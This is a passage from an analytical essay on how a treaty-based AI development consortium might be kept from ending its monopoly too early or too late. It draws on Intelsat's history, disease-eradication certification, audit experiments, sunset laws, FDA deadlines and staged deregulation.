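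Nobody had defined "significant". The US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), discussed the problem in a 1985 order, and JAXA, the Japanese space agency, has published extracts. Negotiators had chosen the word as a compromise between "substantial" and "any". A 1977 procedure required Intelsat to compare its projected costs and charges with and without the traffic it might lose, but set no limit on the acceptable difference. Cowhey and Aronson (1985) report in *The Great Satellite Shootout* that even Intelsat's consultants conceded that the criteria were muddled.

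The first system to pass, in 1974, was Marisat, a US system for ships. Several others followed, for various reasons.

| System | Reviewed | Main reason for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Eutelsat, for western Europe | 1979 | Distances were short, and land lines could carry the traffic |
| Palapa-B, for Indonesia and its neighbours | 1979 | Connecting remote places through Intelsat would have cost too much |
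| Arabsat, for the Arab League | 1980 | The traffic would otherwise have gone over land |
| Algeria's use of the Soviet system Intersputnik | 1980 | Intelsat would lose little traffic |
| US domestic satellites serving Canada | 1982 | Intelsat would have been uneconomical for customers |
| US domestic satellites sending television to Bermuda | 1982 | Bermuda was small and had limited resources |

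Every system in Schwartz's account passed Intelsat's review. Most would have taken little traffic from Intelsat, so leniency may have been reasonable. But most of the applicants were also Intelsat's members and customers, and could vote on one another's proposals. European telephone ministries said they would not use satellites unless they could have their own, and Intelsat apparently accepted that a European system would therefore take no business from it. Any large enough group of members could have made the same argument.

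The formal record also leaves out plans that members dropped. For example, Intelsat discouraged Indonesia from using Palapa-B for a regional satellite news service. An AI consortium could likewise approve every application it received if it persuaded doubtful applicants not to apply.

### Orion's application

On 11 March 1983 a small American company called Orion asked the FCC for permission to launch a satellite over the Atlantic. It had no satellites and no known customers. It planned to sell or lease capacity to large companies for their own data, video and calls, without connecting them to the public telephone network. Orion argued that the economic-harm test did not apply because this was a private service. Four other companies soon applied. One of them, International Satellite, estimated that it would take just over 3% of Intelsat's traffic.

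Intelsat resisted these companies much harder than it had resisted its members' regional systems. Its management organized a unanimous vote against Orion's plan at the assembly in October 1983. In 1984 Intelsat spent $2 million on lobbying. Its consultants forecast that the cost of using its satellites would rise by 15–36% if it lost its monopoly.

Intelsat had a lot to lose on Orion's route. About two thirds of its circuits served the Atlantic region, and roughly half of all its traffic began or ended in the United States. Customers used only about half of its circuits between 1981 and 1983, and a satellite costs almost as much to run half empty as full. Critics blamed the excess capacity on Intelsat's preference for launching large satellites ahead of demand, which Niskanen's theory would predict of a sheltered bureau. A recession and a new transatlantic cable had also reduced demand.

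In August 1984 the director general, Richard Colino, proposed stricter criteria for the economic-harm test. Intelsat would add up the traffic that all of a country's separate systems might take from it over ten years, and could set a cap on the total. Colino also wanted to extend the protection of direct links to financial effects, so a system that led to different prices for different countries might fail.

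Colino's proposal looks like an attempt to raise the standard just as outsiders came close to meeting it. But the existing test had a gap, because ten systems that each took 3% of the traffic could pass separately and together do serious damage. Intelsat's board considered the proposal in June 1985 and did not adopt it.

Comsat's position was even more awkward. It was the only company allowed to sell Intelsat's services in the United States, and it opposed Orion's application at the FCC. If the FCC approved the application anyway, Comsat would have to help submit its competitor's plan to Intelsat.

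### Did the monopoly help poor countries?

Intelsat's main public-interest argument was that competition would raise prices for poor countries. It charged every member the same price for a given service, however much the member used. By its own calculations, this helped about 60 countries.

In an invented example, 90 circuits on busy routes cost Intelsat $1,000 each and 10 circuits on quiet routes cost it $5,000 each. A uniform price of $1,400 per circuit covers the total. A competitor can charge $1,200 on the busy routes and still make a profit. If it takes half of that business, Intelsat has to raise its price by 23%, to about $1,730, which gives its remaining busy-route customers a stronger reason to leave.

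The argument was sound in principle, but critics doubted how much the poor benefited. Many of the countries with little traffic were not poor. Ground equipment accounted for most of the difference in costs between users, and Intelsat's low-powered satellites needed large, expensive ground stations. National telephone companies, especially in developing countries, also added enormous markups to what Intelsat charged them, so much of the benefit may have gone to these companies, which also owned Intelsat, rather than to callers.

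### The United States changes sides

On 28 November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required separate international satellite systems. The FCC conditionally approved several of them in July 1985. They could not connect to the public telephone network, and each needed a foreign country to agree to its service and still had to go through Intelsat's consultation.

The ban on public telephone traffic protected most of Intelsat's income. Ordinary calls made up about 90% of the voice circuits forecast for 1988 on the routes concerned. The government admitted that some companies would break the rule, for instance by using an office switchboard to connect private-line calls to the public network, but it expected to detect any significant breach.

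The FCC also wrote its own definition of significant economic harm. Harm was significant only if Intelsat's expected return on capital fell below what investors could earn without risk. For example, if investors could earn 8% on a safe investment and normally wanted 12% from satellites, a fall in Intelsat's return to 9% would be harmful but not significantly so. The FCC acknowledged that "significant" could have other meanings.

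The United States, Intelsat's most powerful member, had interpreted the test for itself, and it also said that it would not treat a negative finding by Intelsat as binding. A proposal in the House of Representatives would have made such findings binding, but the version that the House passed in May 1985 left this out.

Cowhey and Aronson point to the deregulation of the US telephone market to explain why the United States changed its policy in 1984. Deregulation led officials to ask why they should tolerate a monopoly abroad. Advances in satellites had made competition possible, but they do not explain the change. Large companies wanted cheaper and more flexible private networks. Orion's founders, a former FCC lawyer and a former congressional aide, knew how to present their request as a small step. According to Cowhey and Aronson, no government had seriously considered challenging Intelsat's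 monopoly before the United States did. They wrote for a magazine that generally favoured deregulation, but their account of the motives fits the official record.

PanAmSat, another of the five applicants, launched its first satellite in 1988, 23 years after Early Bird. The launch date comes from *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (Hecker, 2005), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress.

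The warning about poor countries does not seem to have come true in the years that followed. According to Forethought, competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, and its uniform pricing rule extended the cuts to poor ones. In 1999 Comsat said that it charged the same on quiet routes as on the busiest ones, and it had promised to cut voice prices on quiet routes by 4% a year until 2002. But Intelsat's consultants had forecast the effect of losing the whole monopoly, and the United States at first opened only a small part of it. Better technology would also have lowered prices even without new satellite companies.

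### Why the insiders wanted to privatise

Competition reduced the value of what remained of the monopoly. Much of this competition came from cables, which Intelsat did not control. New transatlantic fibre-optic cables entered service in 1996 and could carry 120,000 conversations at once, two and a half times as many as Intelsat's largest satellite. Comsat's share of international telephone and private-line traffic to and from the United States fell from about 70% in 1987 to less than 20% in 1999. Its share of international video fell from nearly 80% in 1993 to about 35%.

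As an international body, Intelsat still had to serve every member at uniform prices, and its decisions required agreement among more than 140 governments. GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* reported in 1996 that many owners thought these duties and the intergovernmental structure made it harder to compete. But Intelsat also often paid no tax and courts could not hold it liable, and its competitors complained about these advantages. Owners and competitors could therefore both support privatisation, though they wanted different versions of it.

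Many of Intelsat's owners had also changed. Van Siclen, of the OECD secretariat, observed in 1996 that some national telephone monopolies had become more like ordinary companies and some faced private competitors. Intelsat's owners could invest in its rivals too. In 1999, more than 50 telecommunications operators, many of them Intelsat owners, were building a new transatlantic cable, and Intelsat's New Zealand owner was the lead investor in a cable across the Pacific. If such an owner lost money on satellites, it might recover some of it from cables.

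The yearly income under exclusivity, *m* in the earlier notation, had fallen, while *o*, the income the owners could expect afterwards, had probably risen, so waiting brought them less than before. Comsat could also expect a large single payment, because the aerospace company Lockheed Martin had agreed to buy it for $2.7 billion. Lockheed Martin told senators that it wanted a stake in Intelsat only if Intelsat became fully private. An ownership limit in the 1962 law blocked the sale, and the bill to privatise Intelsat would remove that limit.

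*S. 376, Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999), the record of a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on the bill, contains testimony from all the main parties, most of whom had money at stake. Comsat's president, Betty Alewine, said that the company could not stand by while its investment in Intelsat lost value. Intelsat's director general, Conny Kullman, who had won election on a platform of privatisation, said that Intelsat had to privatise to survive.

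Kullman could accept privatisation and still have a job, because Intelsat would continue as a company, which Kullman went on to run. If an AI consortium expected to compete after losing its exclusivity, its director would have a similar reason to accept the change.

Comsat was less eager to give up its own monopoly. By then, customers in more than 90 countries could buy capacity directly from Intelsat, but Americans still had to go through Comsat. PanAmSat's lawyer, James Cuminale, cited an FCC finding that Comsat charged on average 68% more than it paid Intelsat. Alewine replied that the figure left out some of Comsat's costs. She wanted to keep direct access closed until Intelsat became private, a delay that would also protect Comsat's business. Her reasons were that Intelsat, which paid no tax, would otherwise compete with companies that did, and would have less incentive to privatise.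 State Department officials saw some merit in the concern about incentives but considered the risk small.

### From treaty body to private company

Intelsat's members privatised part of the organisation first. They agreed unanimously to transfer about a quarter of the fleet to New Skies, a private Dutch company, which received five satellites and a sixth under construction on 30 November 1998. New Skies was not fully independent of Intelsat's owners at first, because Comsat was the largest shareholder in both.

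Cuminale warned senators that privatisation alone might produce an unregulated monopoly, and asked Congress to push for splitting Intelsat into two competing companies of similar size. PanAmSat would have benefited from weaker competitors. The two sides also disagreed about how large Intelsat was relative to PanAmSat. Kullman said the companies had 19 satellites each, while Cuminale left out PanAmSat's domestic satellites and concluded that its international fleet was less than half the size of Intelsat's. Senators had to make sense of these conflicting figures even though satellites are easy to count, and readiness for advanced AI would be much harder to measure.

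In 1999 Intelsat announced that it would privatise. In March 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which set conditions for the new company's access to the American market. The company had to give up all its legal privileges, have a majority of directors independent of the old owners, and sell shares to the public. The FCC could restrict the company's services in the United States if it found that privatisation would harm competition.

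The order of events suggests that Congress influenced the terms of Intelsat's privatisation more than the decision to privatise, although the House of Representatives had passed an earlier bill in 1998, and the threat of legislation may have hurried Intelsat along. Kullman told senators that market forces were driving privatisation and that American pressure could delay it. Kullman may have been right, but was also trying to avoid strict conditions. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) found that most of the companies and experts it interviewed attributed satellite companies' better access to foreign markets more to trade agreements and a worldwide trend towards privatisation than to the act. That finding covers market access for all satellite companies, not Intelsat's reasons for privatising.

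On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all of its assets to a company registered in Bermuda, and its old owners received shares in proportion to their investments. A small intergovernmental body remained to ensure that the company kept serving poor and dependent countries. This oversight protected the members with the most to fear from privatisation and probably made them more likely to agree to it.

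The old owners took much longer to give up their stakes. The ORBIT Act required Intelsat to hold a public share offering by 1 October 2001 to reduce their ownership. According to the FCC (2013), regulators could postpone the deadline until the end of 2002. Congress extended it to the end of 2003 and later to June 2005, and in October 2004 it let Intelsat avoid an offering if the old owners had substantially reduced their stakes another way. In January 2005 they sold the company to four private investment firms, and in April the FCC ruled that no offering was necessary.

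The old owners therefore stayed for more than three years after the first deadline. Telecommunications shares had crashed, and selling at that time could have cost the owners a lot of money, so the delay isn't clear evidence of late bias. The sale also removed their influence more thoroughly than a public offering would have. Still, the episode shows how easily a statutory deadline can move when a company can ask the legislature to extend it.

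In July 2006, with the FCC's approval, Intelsat bought PanAmSat, the company that had first challenged it with a satellite of its own. Cables and other satellite companies still competed with Intelsat, so the merger did not restore its monopoly. But ending Intelsat's legal privileges had not guaranteed that its main challenger would remain independent.

### How far the comparison holds

Intelsat's management and largest owner campaigned for privatisation only after the US government had begun to open the market against their wishes, and cables and new satellites had taken much of Intelsat's business. The case is good evidence that an organisation can change its position when its incentives change, but it gives little reason to expect an AI consortium to do so while its exclusivity is intact.

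An AI consortium might never face the pressure that changed Intelsat's incentives. Intelsat had no power to forbid undersea cables, and its customers switched to them in large numbers. An AI consortium's only lawful competition would come from weaker systems below the legal threshold, and its monopoly could become more valuable as its AI improved. Governments would then have to change its incentives deliberately or overrule it.

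An AI consortium would also be harder to overrule than Intelsat. Intelsat's findings were advisory, so the United States could ignore them and remain a member. An AI consortium's finding that outsiders were not ready would need to be binding, because the ban would protect nobody if governments could ignore the finding. A government that thought the consortium was stalling would then have to win a vote or leave the treaty.

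The most important difference is that Orion threatened Intelsat's revenue, not anyone's safety. If the US government had been wrong to let competitors in, Intelsat would have lost money and some countries might have paid more for calls. The government could have limited the damage with subsidies or tighter restrictions. It could also try competition on a small scale by allowing private networks first. Opening AI development too early might be irreversible, even if governments began by approving a single developer. Intelsat's resistance to Orion is therefore easier to criticise than similar resistance from an AI consortium would be.

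The economic-harm test also made Intelsat's self-interest unusually visible. Because the test directly concerned how much money Intelsat would lose, management could cite lost revenue openly and outsiders could challenge the forecast. An AI consortium worried about its revenue would have to argue instead that outsiders were unsafe, and that claim would be harder to challenge.

Intelsat's agreement also exempted satellites built for national defence. This did little harm to a commercial telephone network, but the same exemption in an AI treaty could let governments build some of the most dangerous systems outside the consortium while civilian developers waited for the end certificate.

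## Rules that change the incentives

Competition changed Intelsat's incentives. If governments could not count on it to do the same for an AI consortium, they would have to change the incentives through rules in the treaty. Those rules would be hard to design, because many that discourage delay also make a premature certificate more attractive, and the founders would not know in advance whether the consortium would be biased toward certifying too late or too early.

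### A certifier separate from the developer

The obvious remedy is for someone other than the consortium to issue the end certificate. The best-known examples come from public health. The World Health Organization (WHO) led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, but asked outside scientists to confirm the result. From 1973, international commissions visited countries that had recently had the disease, and waited at least two years after a country's last known case before certifying it. A global commission led by the Australian virologist Frank Fenner then reviewed the worldwide evidence and concluded in December 1979 that smallpox was gone. WHO's member states accepted the finding in May 1980.

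WHO chose the commissioners itself. It mostly picked scientists and health officials from outside the programmes under review, because countries were unlikely to stop vaccinating based only on assurances from the people who ran the campaign. The commissioners could not search every village, so they relied on national surveillance records and WHO's staff, which they checked through field visits. In 1978 WHO also offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a confirmed case, which gave outsiders a reason to prove WHO wrong.

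Polio eradication has a certification process with more layers. A committee in each country reviews the national evidence, a regional commission assesses it, and a global commission of the regional chairs decides for the world. WHO's regional directors appoint the regional commissioners, who are not supposed to manage the programmes they assess. But WHO also helps run the eradication campaign, so it has a stake in what the commissioners decide.

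The polio commissions do have a good way to check the data. Other diseases also paralyse children, and a competent health system should find at least one such case a year for every 100,000 children under 15. A country that reports neither polio nor other paralysis is probably not looking. Outsiders could test an AI consortium's evaluators similarly, by planting known flaws in a model and counting how many the evaluators find.

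Even so, the commissions' decisions are only as reliable as the surveillance data. In September 2015, after more than a year without a case of wild polio, WHO removed Nigeria from its list of polio-endemic countries. In August 2016 new cases appeared in Borno, a state where the armed group Boko Haram had kept health workers out of many areas. Genetic analysis showed that the virus had been circulating there undetected for about five years. The regional commission required three years without a case, so it had not yet certified Africa as free of wild polio, and it did so only in 2020. Without the waiting period, the data would have supported a false certificate.

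A correct certificate can still lead to a bad decision. In 2015 the global commission certified that wild poliovirus type 2, one of three types, no longer existed. The following spring about 150 countries removed type 2 from their oral vaccine because the weakened virus occasionally caused polio. Wild type 2 has not come back, but strains descended from the vaccine spread among children who lacked immunity. Outside experts who evaluated the switch in 2024 called it a failure and estimated that it had left more than 3,000 children paralysed. The commission had been asked whether the wild virus still existed, not whether the world was ready to stop vaccinating against it. An end certificate could lead to a bad decision in the same way if it stated that known safety methods worked and governments took this to mean that outsiders would use them.

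These commissions are better evidence that a separate certifier guards against early bias than against late bias, because the people running an eradication campaign want to announce success. A separate certifier might add to delay, since its members would still take the blame for a mistake. The certificate for type 2 polio came 16 years after the last natural case in 1999, probably in part because nobody needed a separate finding on type 2 until countries began planning to change the vaccine.

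To reduce late bias, an outside certifier would need its own access to the models and the power to start a review without an invitation from the consortium. The OpenAI–Microsoft panel lacked that power. The certifier could also be required to publish a yearly estimate of the harm from continued exclusivity, to make the victims of delay a little easier to see.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

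A certifier would probably hire inspectors to check the consortium's tests, and those inspectors could have their own conflict of interest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best experiment on this problem. The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to file a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. A plant could reportedly buy an audit for $200 to $300, often less than it would have cost to take the measurements, despite strict formal rules for auditors. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports.

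Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The new rules had four parts:

- the regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work
- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

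Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard, often by a margin too small to attract attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the result. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

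The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. Comparisons from the second year suggest that paying for accuracy helped, but Duflo and colleagues did not randomise that part separately. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries.

A consortium's treaty could copy most of this. Evaluators would produce many test results in the years before a certificate, and a second team could repeat a random sample of them. If a false result has a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty must be more than five times the gain to make cheating unprofitable. The researcher in an earlier example stood to earn $280,000 more for each year that exclusivity ended sooner, so the penalty for a false result that ended it one year sooner would have to exceed $1.4 million. Rechecking more results might be easier than imposing a penalty that large.

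Rechecking also requires something to measure. Two engineers who sample the same chimney in the same month should get similar readings, but two experts may honestly disagree about whether outsiders are ready to build advanced AI. The Gujarat rules would therefore protect the test results better than the final judgement. In Gujarat, the central payer also wanted the truth, or at least had no reason to prefer clean readings. But if member states that profited from exclusivity paid the inspectors year by year, they could reward the ones who kept finding problems. Governments could reduce this risk by paying into the pool at the start, before anyone knew what the inspectors would find.

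Six AI companies are about to adopt a system closer to Gujarat's old one. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, and in December they agreed to dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each is also to have minimum standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish.

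The companies select the auditors, and a company that hires an auditor normally pays it. The accord does not assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund or provide for outsiders to repeat their tests. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies' own boards would review the auditors' reports. In Gujarat, by contrast, the reports went to the regulator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing them, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

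Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could approve safety controls that it had helped to design, or agree to leave the main risks out of its review. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points open. The companies could still settle some of them in their audit contracts, and auditors who value their reputation may be tougher than the cheapest ones in Gujarat. If governments later founded a consortium in a hurry, they might be tempted to take over these contracts unchanged, which would let the consortium choose its own auditors.

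### Dates and default rules

Inspectors improve the evidence but cannot make anybody act on it. A treaty can address this by setting a date for the decision and a default rule for what happens to exclusivity if nobody has decided by then. In theory, a latest date helps against a bias toward ending exclusivity too late, and an earliest date helps against a bias toward ending it too early, but this result rests on the assumption that ending exclusivity could not be catastrophic.

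Finke would give the parties five years to agree on the conditions that a new organisation proposes for relaxing the limits on AI. They would have to agree on a test of safety in that time, but AI would not have to pass it. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government that wanted the limits gone would therefore only have to refuse every proposed condition and then refuse the extension.

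The earlier invented example shows how much this might matter. A certifier with no stake ended the monopoly once the chance of a hidden flaw fell below 2%, and each year of clean tests halved the odds of a flaw. If the chance was 20% at the start, it would be below 1% after five years, and letting the monopoly lapse then would do little harm. If it was 80% at the start, it would still be 11% after five years and 3% after seven. Treaty drafters therefore can't choose the right number of years without knowing how hard the problem is.

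The United States and Russia have already tried a fixed term with a single extension in nuclear arms control. Their New START treaty took effect in 2011 for ten years, and they extended it by the five years it allowed. Its limits ended when the term ran out in February 2026, even though both countries still had thousands of warheads and the danger the limits addressed remained.

A fixed date can also cause trouble before it arrives. Finke points out that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can use the remaining time to prepare, so the limits might have to cover those preparations. A known date also lets everyone who wants to influence the renewal organise around it.

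Forethought's draft treaty sets a deadline for definitive arrangements of five years after AGI, or 2045 at the latest. This deadline is much softer, because exclusivity does not end if members miss it. Intelsat's founding agreement similarly set a target of the start of 1970 for permanent arrangements but kept the interim ones in force until the permanent ones were ready, which took three years longer. That delay is modest for a negotiation among dozens of countries, but members who were content with the interim terms had no reason to hurry.

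The effect of a veto also depends on the default. In Forethought's project, the United States could block anything that needed two thirds of the votes. It could use that veto to keep the monopoly if exclusivity continued by default, and to end it if exclusivity lapsed by default.

#### Sunset reviews

In 1976, Colorado passed the first "sunset" law, which closes an agency unless the legislature renews it. About 35 other states followed within a few years. Roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies.

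Texas kept its law and runs one of the most thorough systems. A commission of mostly legislators, with its own staff, reviews each agency about every twelve years and recommends whether to keep it. Since 1977 the state has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred around 50 more. Most of the others survived, often with changes. Closure by default evidently forces a legislature to examine each agency, but the legislature usually renews it.

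The record is worse for bodies that restrict competition. In 2015, the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons looked for occupations that American states had stopped licensing and found only eight cases in 40 years. Sunset reviewers had often recommended ending a licence, but members of the occupation defended it and legislators usually sided with them. An AI consortium's contractors would have even more to defend. Some of the licences may have deserved to survive, so the small number of repeals doesn't show how often legislatures were wrong.

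Automatic closure can also let politicians threaten a useful agency to win an unrelated dispute. In 2017 Texas legislators failed to renew several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors, during a dispute over property taxes and which toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to save them. Two years later the legislature failed to renew the state's plumbing board, and the governor kept it open with emergency powers he held because of a hurricane. A government could likewise threaten to let an AI ban lapse to win a trade dispute, and there would be no equivalent of a governor with the power to save the ban.

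#### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline may also make the decision worse. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA in return for faster reviews. By 2008, the agency had promised to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, and the fees covered about half the cost of its reviews. The deadline required only a decision, so the FDA could meet it by rejecting a drug or asking for more evidence.

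In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of whether drugs approved shortly before a deadline later proved less safe. They counted drugs that companies withdrew for safety reasons or that received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives the original figures, in which 14% of 97 drugs approved near the deadline had such problems, compared with 3% of 216 others. Carpenter said that nobody could show that two more months would have made the difference for any particular drug.

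The FDA said it could not replicate the numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The objection was serious because fewer than a third of the drugs in the study fell into that group. The two sides disagreed about when the FDA had approved the drugs, or at least about how to measure it.

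That July, Carpenter admitted that the study had omitted four or five black box warnings and accepted other corrections, but said that the FDA's records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the new figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. That is about three times the rate, down from more than four times. The percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful could change the result noticeably.

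A larger problem is that difficult drugs may both take longer to review and be more dangerous. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) tries to address this by matching similar drugs, over a longer period. It again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that those approvals led to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that the agency may have cut short its late discussions of labels and how to manage known risks. Matching can account only for differences the researchers could measure. Other work found no connection between the overall length of FDA reviews and serious adverse events, though a rushed final month could do harm in a review of any length.

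The evidence is good enough to make treaty drafters wary of a hard deadline for the end certificate. The last tasks before certification would be setting the conditions for new developers and planning the response to an accident, the sort of work that Carpenter and colleagues suspect the FDA of hurrying. The FDA could also safely refuse approval, whereas a certifier facing a lapse would know that exclusivity was about to end whatever it decided, and might sign a weak certificate so that at least some conditions applied.

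A milder rule would require the certifier to publish a decision with reasons at regular intervals, such as every two years, but allow the decision to be "not yet". This would reduce delay caused by inattention and give critics published reasons to challenge, without ending the monopoly by default. It would do less to stop a certifier determined to stall.

Governments could also choose a default that ended the consortium's privilege but kept the ban. If nobody had issued a certificate by the deadline, the consortium would have to stop its own training runs too. Its shareholders would then earn no monopoly profit from new models during a delay, and outsiders still could not build anything dangerous. However, safety research that needed new models would stop, a secret project elsewhere could catch up, and managers might certify too early to avoid the shutdown. Nobody seems to have tried a rule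 like this, so the case for it rests only on reasoning about incentives.

### Money and jobs

The deadlines above rely on threats. Governments could instead pay in advance for the end of the monopoly, to try to make the certificate's date matter less to the people who influence it.

The simplest step is a closure budget, which member states would set aside when the consortium is founded to pay for severance, archives, secure storage of the models and a successor's first years. American nuclear regulation similarly requires owners of running reactors to set aside money for dismantling them, in funds they cannot spend on anything else. This ensures that taxpayers don't have to pay for the dismantling, but it is not evidence that owners close reactors any sooner.

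The polio campaign shows what can happen without such a fund. By the mid-2010s it was paying for more than a thousand WHO posts, many of them in African countries where the same staff also ran measles vaccination and looked for outbreaks of other diseases. Eradicating polio therefore threatened health services that had little to do with it, and WHO had to plan for the loss of the money during the campaign. There is no sign that anybody prolonged the campaign to protect those services, since the virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan. But an AI consortium should avoid using monopoly income to pay for services that its members want to keep.

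Guaranteeing managers and support staff jobs after the monopoly ends would reduce their bias toward ending it late. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the Resolution Trust Corporation closed on time even though only a quarter of its employees had such guarantees. The guarantee should not depend on how large the new AI industry becomes, or it will give employees a reason to end the monopoly early.

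Suppose a manager earns $150,000 at the consortium and expects to earn $100,000 elsewhere. If the treaty promised to top up the manager's income to $150,000 until ten years after the founding, whenever exclusivity ended, the manager would lose no income from a certificate in year six. A bonus for each year of exclusivity encourages delay, while a bonus on certification encourages haste, as the Treuhand's performance pay may have done. Paying evaluators a bonus if they are still at work on a fixed calendar date encourages neither. It would also help prevent departures like those that slowed the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which had no power to make retention payments.

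Top-ups can't help with researchers who expect to earn far more after exclusivity ends. Governments usually deal with this through a cooling-off period. American law, for example, makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they join a bank they have recently supervised. A similar rule for researchers may weaken their wish to please one future employer, but it does little to stop them from favoring an early end to exclusivity, because ending it a year sooner still brings the higher salary a year sooner. It may even lead staff to leave the consortium, since anyone who expects a certificate next year has a reason to resign now and begin the waiting period.

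A bar that ended on a fixed date would work better. If the lead evaluators could not work for, invest in or start a frontier AI company until twelve years after the founding, they would gain no more from issuing a certificate in year eight than in year eleven. The bar would also have to cover evaluators who resigned. Compensating twenty evaluators at $280,000 a year each for two years would cost about $11 million, a small sum for the project. The rule might still deter some of the best applicants, courts in some countries might refuse to enforce it, and the old incentive would return after year twelve.

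These arrangements would do little about sincere belief or fear of blame, and member governments would still keep their shares of the profit. Governments could cap those profits, or agree on a fixed schedule of payments that continued after exclusivity ended, much as OpenAI and Microsoft did when they gave up trying to define AGI.

### Opening in stages

All the rules so far assume a single decision, which makes both mistakes serious. Finke instead envisages raising the limit on computing power in steps, each with its own condition. Outsiders could train somewhat larger models, the certifier could watch what happened, and the next step could wait if something went wrong.

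In the invented example, possible damage of 100 and a loss of 1 for each year of delay gave the threshold of 2%. Suppose a first step would deliver 30% of the benefits but could do only 10% of the damage. Delaying this step would lose 0.3 a year, and its possible damage is 10, so the step becomes worthwhile once the chance of a flaw falls below 6%. Starting from 20%, clean tests bring the chance below that after two years instead of four. The remaining step, with 70% of the benefits and 90% of the damage, has a threshold of just under 1.6%, which the tests still reach in the fourth year. The public therefore gets some of the benefits two years sooner and the rest no later than before.

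That result depends on the first step being much safer than the last. If governments began by licensing one outside developer to build anything, that developer might be able to do as much damage as a whole industry. With damage of 100 and a delay cost of 0.3, the threshold would be 0.6%, and the first step should come later than full opening would have. Limiting what outsiders may build should therefore take priority over limiting their number.

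Computing power is an imperfect measure for this because, as Finke notes, AI would keep improving under a fixed limit as developers found better data and algorithms. Leaving the limit unchanged would therefore slowly open up the monopoly without anyone planning it. If the consortium could lower the limit to compensate, as MAGIC could, it might cancel a step that the member states had already approved. The treaty would need to specify who could reverse a step and on what evidence.

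The European Union ended its members' postal monopolies in much the same way. A 1997 directive let each country reserve letters lighter than 350 grams for its national postal service. The limit fell to 100 grams in 2003 and 50 grams in 2006, and legislators planned to end the monopolies entirely in 2009. The reductions took effect on time, but the final step was delayed to the end of 2010 for most countries and the end of 2012 for eleven others. The delay protected the most valuable part of the monopolies, since letters under 50 grams made up most of the business.

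Congress opened the American airline industry faster. Under the 1978 law, each airline could add one route a year with little interference from the Civil Aeronautics Board. The board lost its power over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over fares a year later. It could not postpone these dates, or its own closure, by finding that airlines were unready. But Congress could accept the risk of opening the industry too soon because the worst likely result was a fare war, while the founders of an AI consortium could not accept the risk of ending its monopoly too soon.

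Ending the monopoly in stages would keep the consortium in existence longer and give it more decisions to influence. A body that has to assess readiness at each of six steps will need staff for all six, and can defend every delay as temporary. The first outsiders admitted could also oppose admitting others, as the established airlines opposed newcomers. Governments might limit these problems by fixing the number of steps in the treaty, setting a decision date for each, and cutting the consortium's staff as its role shrank.

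### The rules compared

| Rule | Effect on late bias | Effect on early bias | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate certifier | Reduces it if the certifier can start a review and get its own data; fear of blame may add delay | Reduces it | The smallpox and polio commissions, which mostly faced programmes eager to declare success |
| Randomly assigned inspectors, paid from a common pool and rechecked | Reduces it | Reduces it | Duflo and colleagues: strong for pollution readings, untested for broad judgements |
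| Exclusivity lapses on a set date | Reduces it most | Worsens it and may force an unsafe opening | New START expired on schedule; Texas legislators used renewals as bargaining chips |
| Exclusivity continues until certified | Worsens it | Reduces it | Intelsat's interim arrangements lasted three years longer than planned |
| Regular reasoned decisions, with "not yet" allowed | Reduces it somewhat | May worsen it through haste | Drug approvals before deadlines, where the data are disputed |
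| Consortium must also stop at the deadline | Reduces it | Worsens it as the deadline approaches | None |
| Closure budget and guaranteed posts | Reduces it among managers and support staff | Little effect, unless the posts depend on a large AI industry | Weak: the Resolution Trust Corporation closed on time, but few of its staff had guarantees |
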